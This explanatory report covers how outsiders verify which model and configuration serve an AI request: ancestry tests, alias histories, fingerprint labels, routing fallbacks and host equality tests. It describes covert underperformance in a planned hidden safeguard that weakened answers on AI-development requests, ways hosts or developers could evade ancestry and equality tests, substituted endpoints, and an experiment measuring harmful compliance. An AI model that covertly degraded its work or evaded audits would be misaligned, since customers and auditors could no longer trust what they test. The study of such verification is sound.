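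If A's developer wanted to test the bank's model, it would take these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of A's training examples, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and note the position $t_i$ of each in the training order.
2. Give each example to the suspect *g* and obtain the log-probability that it assigns to the text.
3. Do the same with a reference model that is independent of A, and subtract the result. Some sentences are easy for any model to predict, and this step removes much of that variation.
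4. Rank the examples by this difference and by their position in training, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Convert the correlation into a p-value.

The statistic from the fourth step is

$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log p_g(x_i) - \log p_0(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big),$$

where $p_g$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities from the suspect and the reference model, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of A's training run. If that is true, every order of the examples is equally likely, whatever data went into the suspect. The p-value is therefore exact and does not depend on a choice of controls.

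The correlations are typically tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.02 could easily arise by chance across 1,000 examples, but across 100,000 it would do so less than once in a billion tries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, all derived from Pythia or OLMo, another family with public training data. They report p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, though their detailed results list seven above that level. In three of the exceptions, the fine-tuning that hid the model's descent had also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. Unrelated models, including a Pythia model trained with a different random seed, gave p-values above 0.1.

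The test also exposed a probable error in a published development record. According to its documentation, one 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model was trained on the deduplicated data. The model showed no correlation with the order of that data, but its correlation with the order of the original data had a p-value of about $10^{-60}$, so it was almost certainly trained on the original version. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, and they could not have found the mistake by checking its hash.

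The main obstacle is that the tester must know the order of A's training data, which usually only A's developer knows. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could check the result. The test also works better if the host returns log-probabilities, but if it returns only text, the tester can estimate them by sampling. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test costs about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

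They also tried two ways to identify a model's ancestor from text the model had already written, without querying the model. The first looks for phrases that match A's training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. The second needs only a few hundred, but A's developer has to retrain the last part of A several times with the data in a different order, then check whether the text is more likely under the original than under the retrained versions. Most of the evidence for the second method comes from tiny models with 3 million weights. The method lost its power after a fairly modest amount of fine-tuning, so it would probably not work on a rejection letter that B had drafted.

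### Inherited mistakes

Manuscript scholars work out which copies are related by comparing the variants they inherited. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The method selects 40 questions that the source model answers incorrectly from 3,000 multiple-choice questions in a public benchmark. For each one, the source model must clearly prefer the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model should rarely choose that answer. The tester then measures how often the suspected derivative gives the same wrong answers. In one example, an instruction-tuned derivative of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a model from a later Qwen generation matched on 10.

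Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.967. This is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 means that every related pair scores higher than every unrelated one.

A test with a high AUROC can still flag many unrelated models when few of the models tested are related. Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. Suppose a regulator used it to check 1,000 models, of which 10 descended from A. It would flag about nine of those 10, but also about 10 of the other 990, so around half of the flagged models would be unrelated to A. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

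They also tested Nikolić and colleagues' method and found an AUROC of only 0.556 on their main benchmark. In many of those comparisons, the source model received plain text, but the suspect received prompts wrapped in a chat template's extra formatting. When both models received plain text, the AUROC rose to 0.988 with the same weights, slightly above Stemma's 0.965 under the same conditions. An outsider usually has to test a whole served system, and a change in formatting alone can hide the ancestry of its weights.

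Stemma was much less sensitive to such changes. In another experiment with different system prompts, retrieved documents and output settings, it reached an AUROC of 0.995. A test of ancestry should not be affected by these parts of the served system, but this means it can't show whether any of them has changed.

### Finding several ancestors

B8 descends from both B and A, and a merged model can have several direct parents. Checking each candidate separately makes a false match more likely as the list grows. Qiu and colleagues instead consider all the candidates together and try to find every ancestor among them.

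The procedure measures how far the suspect model's answers are from each candidate's. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally distant. The tester repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates to see how often chance would make one stand out as much as the closest one does. If this is rare, the tester moves the closest candidate into the "provenance set" and repeats the process with the rest until none stands out. The paper claims that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time at the usual threshold.

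Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models with up to 3 billion weights. In tests with 50 candidates, including two true ancestors, the set their method returned contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. They normally used 100,000 prompts, far more than Nikolić and colleagues did, although performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000.

The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so the set may include models that aren't ancestors. It also relies on ancestors being unusually close to the suspect. If fine-tuning had erased nearly all of A's influence, A would look like any other candidate and the procedure would leave it out.

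Qiu and colleagues also propose using a high p-value as evidence that a model does not infringe anyone's rights. This goes too far, because a test with too few prompts would also tend to give a high p-value. A developer who relied on a high p-value would need to show that the test could have detected a real ancestor.

### Screening without choosing the prompts

An auditor may have only a log of ordinary requests and answers. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee studied what an auditor can learn from such a log, using 182 model variants from six families. The auditor couldn't choose the prompts, and the host returned one log-probability for each token. A score computed from these log-probabilities separated descendants of a known model from other members of the same family with an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00. This comparison is difficult because models in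 the same family are hard to tell apart.

The same score could not identify which derivative the host was running or reconstruct the family tree. It also failed when the host used a system prompt designed to defeat it, or when the host returned no log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, an auditor who knew the prompts could still compare the wording of answers. Kim and Lee recommend passive evidence for "triage", or deciding which models deserve closer investigation. They also argue that a transparency rule requiring hosts to return one log-probability per token would place little burden on them.

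Attempts to recover a whole family tree assume much better access to the models. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), the verifier can submit any text to every model and get a log-probability for each token in it. The verifier also needs to know which tasks the developers might have fine-tuned the models for. A bank's customer would have neither this access nor this knowledge of the tasks.

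### When a convenient signal fails

Many hosts report how many tokens each prompt contained, because they charge by the token. The count depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and related models often share one. These counts are easy to compare and don't vary with the wording of the answer. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether they can show that two models belong to the same family.

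Chen sent 30 texts to each of two endpoints and, for each text, subtracted one endpoint's token count from the other's. A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens every time, so the counts from two endpoints with the same tokenizer and formatting should differ by a constant. The score was the share of texts with the most common difference. On 12 pairs of endpoints, a threshold of 0.725 separated the same-family pairs from the rest without error.

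The threshold had classified the first 12 pairs perfectly, so Chen fixed it and tried it on 12 new pairs. Only six produced enough data, because hosts limited the number of requests, blocked some routes or left out the counts. The test correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related ones, missing a pair of Qwen 3.8 models and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models. The tokenizers or the formatting may have differed within those families, but the experiment couldn't show which.

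Six pairs are too few for a reliable error rate, and Chen took the families from product names, which don't prove that one model's weights came from another's. Even with better data, token counts would be poor evidence of descent, because the bank could train a new model from scratch with A's tokenizer and its counts would match A's exactly.

### Shared data, distillation and evasion

Distillation makes ancestry harder to define and detect. A distilled model is trained to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher, but its weights may come from somewhere else. DeepSeek, for example, made several small models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its larger R1 model. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared some of these with 33 candidates. The top-ranked candidate was always either the documented base model or a relative from the same developer. The teacher's influence was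 much harder to detect. As a group, the distilled models did not differ significantly from other models made by Chinese laboratories (p = 0.13, from only 13 models).

Whether a distilled model's teacher counts as its ancestor depends on why someone is asking. A licence might cover only the teacher's weights, or it might also restrict training on its outputs. If the concern is corrupt training data, a distilled model could pick up the resulting errors from its teacher's text without inheriting any of its weights. The test based on training order can't fully distinguish distillation from weight copying, because a model trained on A's outputs is not independent of A's training run either. Rejecting independence therefore doesn't by itself prove that anyone copied A's weights.

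Most of the reported accuracies assume that nobody is trying to evade detection. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their test against developers who didn't know how it worked, and they accept that someone could alter a model's outputs to reduce its resemblance to its parent. Someone who knew which public benchmark Stemma draws on could train a model to answer those questions differently, though private questions would make this harder. A host could also rewrite the token counts it reports, or route suspicious-looking prompts to an unrelated model.

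### Testing the bank's model

If an outside tester reached B through loan-1 on Monday and B8 on Friday, a good ancestry test should link loan-1 to A on both days. The bank would then have strong reason to think the warning about A's data applied all week, even if it had lost every training record.

An ancestry test wouldn't help Friday's applicant, because B and B8 both descend from A and the tester would expect a positive result from either. Using B as the candidate parent wouldn't help much, because B8 is a rounded copy of B and would also match it closely. The bank could run the training-order test with the order of its own loan files, which might distinguish B from a different fine-tuned version of A. But B8 inherited its weights from B after that training, so it would carry traces of the same order.

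A positive result also gives no information about the system prompt or filters in use on Friday. Ancestry tests are designed to ignore small differences between closely related models, but a tester would have to look for those differences to tell B from B8.

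## What do a model's name and version string identify?

A customer without the weights or the operator's internal records can still read the model name returned with an answer. That name is often the only identifier in an audit or a complaint. It identifies the service the customer requested, but whether it also identifies a particular set of weights depends on how the operator handles the request.

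### From the name to the loaded weights

When a program sends a request to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), the request includes a model name. The operator's software looks up which checkpoint that name refers to. An alias can refer to different checkpoints over time, but a snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should keep referring to the same one.

A router then sends the request to a server. A large service runs many copies of a model on many machines, and engineers rarely update them all at once, so two copies may use different hardware or different versions of the inference engine. The router may also select between different models. The server that receives the request combines the question with a system prompt, applies any filters, and runs the weights already in its memory.

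The caller sees very little of this. They know which name they sent, and the response usually contains a name too, sometimes a more specific one. A few services add a label for the system that produced the answer. The operator's software writes these names and labels into the response, and it can do so without inspecting the weights in memory. If the bank's engineer had set loan-1 to return "version B" with each answer and forgotten to change the setting on Friday, the branches would have received a precise but incorrect version string.

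Many customers also go through an intermediary that passes requests to several hosts. The intermediary looks up the model's name, and then the host does too. The customer learns only what the intermediary chooses to report about the host's lookup.

### Eleven models behind one DeepSeek name

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes a dated record of changes to its API, which makes it possible to follow one alias for two years. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name deepseek-chat led to the following models:

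| From | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | DeepSeek-V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
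| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with "thinking" off) |

V3.1-Terminus lasted only a week.

DeepSeek announced these changes, and many customers would have welcomed them because a program written in May 2024 could keep using the same name and get a better model each time. An auditor who recorded only the name "deepseek-chat" can't tell which of the listed versions they tested. If they also recorded the date, they can look up the version, except perhaps for a test run on the day of a change, since the entries give no time of day.

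A second alias, deepseek-reasoner, began in January 2025 as the name for R1, a separate reasoning model. From that August, both aliases pointed to the same model, and deepseek-reasoner turned on a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering. Comparing the two names in early 2025 therefore meant comparing two models, but in December it meant comparing two settings of one model.

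The changelog is DeepSeek's own account, and it contains at least one apparent error. In the entry that introduces deepseek-reasoner as R1, DeepSeek also tells users they can call V3 by that name. A reader can guess what DeepSeek meant, but an investigator who needed to know which model was running that day would want a second source.

A model name that includes a version number doesn't necessarily identify a fixed snapshot. DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-v4-flash in April 2026 for a preview model. On 31 July it moved the name to a new version with the same architecture and size but different weights, after redoing only the later stages of training. A definition of identity based on family and size would treat the two versions as one model. The July update applied only to the API, so people using DeepSeek's app or website stayed on the earlier version.

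In September, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and redirected its name to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture and can interpret images. According to DeepSeek's *Your First API Call*, the service still accepts the retired name. The recommended replacement, deepseek-flash, moved to another version on 17 October. Redirecting a retired name keeps customers' software working, but anyone repeating an old test would get results from a different model with no error message.

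### 69,600 labels from OpenAI

OpenAI offers dated snapshots for customers who don't want a moving alias, and some of its responses also include a label called system_fingerprint. OpenAI says the label identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the underlying system has changed. OpenAI assigns the label rather than deriving it from the model's outputs, so it isn't a behavioural fingerprint, despite its name.

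Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the label could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 labels, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests from one US account and one internet address. They also fixed the seed (a number that controls random choices) and set the temperature (which controls how much randomness the model uses) to zero. Since they kept everything in their own setup constant, they attribute the variation in the labels to OpenAI's side.

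| Name requested | Distinct labels | Share of the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Four of the six names are dated snapshots, and their labels varied too. The chance that two responses picked at random from one name's records have the same label is at most the share of the most common label. Even for the steadiest snapshot, the two labels would therefore differ more than four times in five, so a developer who followed OpenAI's advice and investigated every change would be investigating almost constantly.

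The label could still help a customer check which snapshot an alias was using, although it could not show that the snapshot's configuration had stayed the same. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 labels with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of that snapshot's labels, and the alias pointed there at the time, according to OpenAI's documentation. The alias gpt-4.1 had a similar overlap with its own snapshot, at 156 labels. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no labels with any other name. Another 67 labels appeared under gpt-4.1 but never under its snapshot, and it is unclear from the study whether those requests went to a different checkpoint or to machines that the snapshot's requests happened not to reach.

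Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names resolved stably enough to support a claim about a tested system. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that requests under one name reached many serving configurations, if the labels mean what OpenAI says they mean. The study counted labels but did not compare answers or inspect weights. A new label could reflect a software update or a different type of graphics processor, with the same checkpoint loaded throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to configurations that differ materially, and a count of labels can't establish that.

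OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers, so an unchanged label does not prove that the whole system is unchanged. If the label leaves out the safety filters, for example, OpenAI could replace a filter without changing the label. To find out whether the variation matters, someone would have to collect answers along with their labels and check whether answers with different labels differ more than answers with the same label. This is getting harder because OpenAI has marked the label field as deprecated (kept for now, but not recommended) and left it out of its newer Responses API.

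### Two routes to one Gemini model

In June 2026, a researcher working alone made a more direct comparison of how a model behaved under a single name, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, which is an alias for one of Google's models. The researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests, with the same system prompt and settings, to Google's API and to OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to hosts. Both copies of each request went out at the same time, so day-to-day changes could not explain a difference between the routes.

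Eleven AI models graded the answers. By their median judgment, the system complied harmfully with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. A simpler automatic check for an explicit marker of acceptance gave 57% and 6%, but it missed some of Google's answers because they left out the marker. On that measure, 51 requests were accepted only through OpenRouter and none only through Google. Randomness would have produced disagreements in both directions. When the researcher later sent every request through OpenRouter twice as a control, there were nine disagreements in each direction.

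OpenRouter also returned a more specific identifier, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219, which looks like the name of a snapshot. Over twelve days, the automatically measured acceptance rate under that string was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. Google's own API returned a "not found" error when the researcher requested the dated version, so a customer could not check the string with the model's developer.

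On 23 June, the researcher set OpenRouter to use one route at a time. The two routes, which OpenRouter labelled as two Google services, accepted 27% and 2% of the requests while returning the same dated string. This suggests that the rate could have fallen without any change to a model if OpenRouter had started sending more requests to the stricter route. But no mixture of 27% and 2% produces 57%, so either at least one route had changed since 11 June, or OpenRouter had earlier been using some other route.

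These figures don't show that the weights differed, because the routes could have run the same checkpoint with different system prompts or filters. The researcher ruled out Google's adjustable content filter as the cause, since turning it off left the rate on Google's API about the same. The researcher thought different prompts or policies were more likely than a second checkpoint, but no test available to a customer could determine which it was.

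The experiment covered one alias, one intermediary and 100 requests, and most of the results rest on a single answer to each request. Answers were noisy enough that 36 of the 100 decisions on the OpenRouter route flipped between the first two runs, although the total stayed at 57. Each point in the twelve-day series comes from one run, so the downward direction is more reliable than the individual values. The route labels came from OpenRouter, and the researcher could not confirm that they matched real Google services. Because the researcher designed the set-up to draw out compliance, the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The experiment shows that a name and a dated string can both stay fixed while the measured safety of the service changes a great deal, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

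### When another model answers

Operators sometimes deliberately send a request to a model other than the one the user selected. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected another model. The switch applied to individual messages, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. A conversation could therefore contain answers from two models, and a user who didn't ask might attribute all of them to the one they had chosen.

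From the model's release on 9 June 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5 similarly fell back to Opus 4.8 when classifiers flagged them as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Anthropic disclosed these redirections in its launch statement, where it promised to inform users each time one happened and reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic handled a fourth category differently. For requests about developing frontier language models, the original system card stated that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, as quoted by Willison in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Another passage, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three possible methods:

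- changing the prompt
- using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone

Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The first two methods change the served system but not the weights. The third would change the served weights slightly. In every case, the caller would have seen the name Fable 5, which would have been correct in the sense that no other model had replaced it. But a researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could build training software might have reported the score of a deliberately weakened configuration as the model's ability.

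After protests from AI researchers, Anthropic soon dropped the hidden version, apologised, and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It also told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests sent through the API would return a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to match and noted the revision in a changelog, but kept the card's title and 9 June date. A citation of "the Fable 5 system card" could therefore refer to either of two accounts of the safeguards unless it includes the revision date.

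Anthropic now labels each redirected answer in its apps with the model that wrote it, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. After a switch, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back, so Opus also answers later questions that no classifier would have flagged. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so two people could type the same question and get answers from different models because of a document one of them attached.

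API customers have to set up this switching themselves. If they don't, a blocked request returns the status code for a successful request, with a separate field giving the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the status code could therefore log a blocked request as an ordinary answer from Fable 5.

### The same model at different hosts

With open-weight models, each host decides how to run the weights. A host may quantize them, as the bank's engineer did with B, and may not tell customers. For example, the weight precision field is blank on the catalogue page for *DeepSeek V3.2* from EmpirioLabs, a small host. Li and colleagues mention quantization and safety wrappers among the ways hosts may differ, but they measured neither, so their study can't show how many hosts lower the precision.

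Measurements from late 2025 still varied considerably between hosts. Listed prices tended to stay close to the developer's, while speed, the amount of text an endpoint accepted and the way it reported errors varied more. Some of these differences change the answer. For example, EmpirioLabs limits a DeepSeek V3.2 answer to 32,768 tokens, while Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a limit of 65,536. A long piece of code could therefore be complete from Google but cut off from EmpirioLabs, even if both loaded identical weights.

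Filters can differ between hosts of closed models too. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for its Fable models in its own apps and platform; Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services were to follow. In the meantime, the same biology question could get an answer from Fable on one service and fall back to Opus on another. Filters may also differ between customers of one host. In November 2026, DeepSeek added a safety check to its API that reviews a request and its answer only if the customer turns it on.

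Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. DeepSeek moved its main alias off V3.2 in April 2026, while EmpirioLabs planned to offer V3.2 until 8 July and then let requests for it fail. Failed requests are less convenient than DeepSeek's practice of redirecting old names, but safer for anyone relying on an earlier test, because users can't mistake an error for a result. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists V4.1-Flash and its October update under separate names, so a customer there could keep requesting the original September version after DeepSeek's deepseek-flash alias had switched to the update.

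Customers have good reasons to switch between hosts, which makes it even harder to tell later which system answered. Li and colleagues estimated that choosing the best available host for each request would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%, compared with using the developer's own service. They didn't test whether the answers would have been equally good. A customer who needs consistency can usually tell an intermediary to use only one host, but still has to trust what that host says about the precision of the weights and the filters around them.

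## Can an outsider tell which model is answering?

A customer who doesn't want to rely on the host's word can examine the answers. The easiest test is to ask the model what it is, but a language model can't inspect the file its weights came from. It generates a description of itself as it does any other text, using patterns from its training data and whatever is in the prompt. A model trained on another model's output may therefore give the other model's name, and a model whose system prompt identifies it as Llama will usually give that name.

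*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these descriptions reveal by putting questions such as "Who developed you?" to the original and quantized versions of four open-weight models, 500 times each. The answers gave the model's family and developer but nothing more specific. Fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization succeeded, and the models often refused or made up a figure. A system prompt stating that the model was Llama, made by Meta, greatly reduced the number of correct answers from three of the same models, although a few replies contradicted the prompt. Friday's applicant could not have relied on the model's own answer to learn whether B or B8 had handled the application.

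A self-description can still support other evidence. *Forty Questions* describes an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that called itself Gemma 4, a Google model, in two replies out of three. Maverick endpoints from two other hosts named Llama every time. The suspect endpoint's answers to unrelated questions also resembled Gemma 4's, and for each of three test messages the host billed exactly the number of tokens Gemma 4 would have used. The host replied that it was running Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick but did not address the token counts. Together, the three kinds of evidence make a strong case that the endpoint was running Gemma 4. The self-description is the weakest, because one line in a system prompt could have changed it.

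### Comparing two samples of text

Most later work on testing hosts starts from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The tester chooses a set of prompts and collects completions from the endpoint under test and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine. The null hypothesis is that both give the same distribution of answers to those prompts. Two copies of the same system will still give different answers by chance, so the tester has to check whether answers differ more between the two sources than within one source.

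This requires a way to score how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues use a simple string kernel, a function that compares two pieces of text. It lines up two completions of the same prompt, *y* and *y′*, and counts the positions where they have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i].$$

The score is crude, since one extra word at the start shifts everything after it. But it is quick to compute and needed fewer samples than the alternatives in the paper.

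The test then combines three averages of this score into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k].$$

The first term is the average score for two completions from the reference *P*, the second is the average for two from the endpoint *Q*, and the third uses one from each. Suppose pairs from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, pairs from the endpoint at 14, and mixed pairs at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the two sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

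A permutation test can show whether 6 is unusually large. The tester pools all the completions, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the source of an answer makes no difference, the real grouping should look like any of the random ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 random groupings give a value of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt. Its median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a host recognise its own model's output. The test was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It usually detected fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the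 test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

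A failed test shows that the served system's answers differ from the reference's, but the cause could be quantization, a watermark, a wrongly implemented setting or different weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Perplexity may have served a different model, but its answers also seemed less varied than the reference's, which a host could cause with the correct weights by allowing less randomness. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a coding benchmark, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

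### What gets past an equality test

Cai and colleagues tried the test on a host that mixes genuine and substituted answers. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight model, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the detection rate was usually close to 5% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

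This is hard to reconcile with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. Their figure is a median that also covers watermarks and 4-bit quantization. It comes from a version of the test that draws extra samples from the reference instead of shuffling, which can make the test more sensitive. It is unclear how much of the difference these two factors explain, so passing an equality test is weak evidence that a host has not quantized a small model.

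Other tests based on text did no better against quantization. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell original from quantized models were right about half the time, the same as guessing. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Checking for identical text doesn't work either, because even with randomness turned off, none of the hosts' answers to 100 prompts exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines.

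An outsider can learn more from log-probabilities than from answers alone. Suppose B recommends approving a particular application with probability 0.62 and B8 with probability 0.60. Someone who sees only the recommendations would need nearly 5,000 from each version before the difference reached two standard errors. If the host returns log-probabilities, a single answer shows the 0.62 or the 0.60.

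But a small gap can have an innocent cause, since Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities also shifted when they ran the same weights with different inference software or graphics processors. The tester also needs the reference weights, which rules out most closed models. A host can also stop returning log-probabilities, and four of the 11 services in the study did not provide them in March 2025. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a host determined to cheat, and they favour hardware evidence.

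### Half-known facts, tool choices and single words

Later methods look for something that differs between models but stays the same when an honest host changes a prompt or a setting. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts that a model has only partly learned. Nearly every model can name the capital of France, so that question can't distinguish them. If a fact is too obscure, a model's answer may change each time. *KBF* therefore uses questions between these extremes, where a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models give less often. In a trial with four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, while the other three gave those answers 44–79% of the time.

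The tester asks the developer's official API to suggest obscure numerical facts, and keeps the questions about them that it answers consistently. The tester then repeats these questions to measure how often the official model's answers change, and calculates an upper limit for that rate. Finally, the tester puts the questions to the suspect endpoint and flags it if its answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than the limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the official model's answers changed on 1.3% of 224 questions, which gives a limit of about 4.4%. A reseller's endpoint whose answers differed on 5.4% of questions passed, because chance could explain the excess over the limit. Two other endpoints failed, with differences on 13.4% and 43.8% of questions.

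Fang and colleagues tested KBF on all pairs of 16 models. It caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price band, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of endpoints serving the advertised model. A true false-alarm rate of 10% could still fairly easily produce no false alarms in 16 tests, though another 28 tests in September 2026 also produced none. They then tested 28 endpoints from six resellers and found seven inconsistent with the official model, two of them near the threshold. Six of the seven were Claude models. They did not establish the cause of the inconsistencies.

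AgentProv, another 2026 method, tests models that use software tools to carry out tasks as agents. It offers the model several tools that would do the same job and records which ones it chooses. *Forty Questions* cites AgentProv's finding that Model Equality Testing rejects the claimed model 67% of the time when the host is running that model but has added a system prompt. Such a rejection is an error if the host's claim covers only the weights, but not if it covers the whole served system.

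*Forty Questions* identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give similar answers, but each has a few unusual ones that it tends to repeat. The method records how often each of 94 models gives each answer, then finds the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. With forty answers, it identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. Adding a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

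The paper then applied the method to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched their advertised model. The endpoint that called itself Gemma 4 was one of the four exceptions. Another probably ran the advertised model, Kimi K2.5, with reasoning mode turned off. The paper could not explain the other two, one of which was Mistral's own API for a Mistral model.

A second, more sensitive test compared each of the same 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same model. It flagged 22, including 18 that had matched their claimed model in the first test. Some of the differences between hosts came from reasoning mode. Eleven of the 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints used it on almost every request, while three never did.

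### Honest changes that look like substitution

All of these methods compare a service with the model in one reference configuration, or a few at most. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested them on an honest host that uses a different configuration. They ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows, and every method they tried wrongly rejected the host in at least one. Model Equality Testing rejected it every time the host turned reasoning off. The methods meant to tolerate changes tolerated mainly the ones their designers had anticipated. KBF, for example, had raised no false alarms when Fang and colleagues varied the role prompt, temperature and retrieved documents, but it rejected 67.5% of honest tests under the model's "thinking" settings.

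Collecting more data makes false alarms more common, because a change of settings alters the answers and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues quadrupled the number of coding tasks in their own test but kept a single reference configuration, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0%.

A more lenient threshold would not solve the problem either. On their measure of distance from the default configuration, three honest configurations scored between 4.6 and 13.5. Three altered versions of the weights, including a 4-bit copy and one that no longer refused harmful requests, scored between 1.7 and 3.1. Any threshold that accepted the honest configurations would also accept all three altered versions.

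CertClaim instead makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. The tester lists them, runs the genuine model in each one, and compares the suspect service with them all. The tester rejects the claim only if no single configuration fits all the evidence, so the host can't pass by resembling one permitted configuration on one measure and a different one on another. CertClaim's false-alarm rate was statistically consistent with the 5% target in all 18 experimental settings, although the measured rate was 7.1% in one of them. Its average AUROC was 0.992, but the figure was only 0.877 for models made by merging the claimed weights with those of a closely related model.

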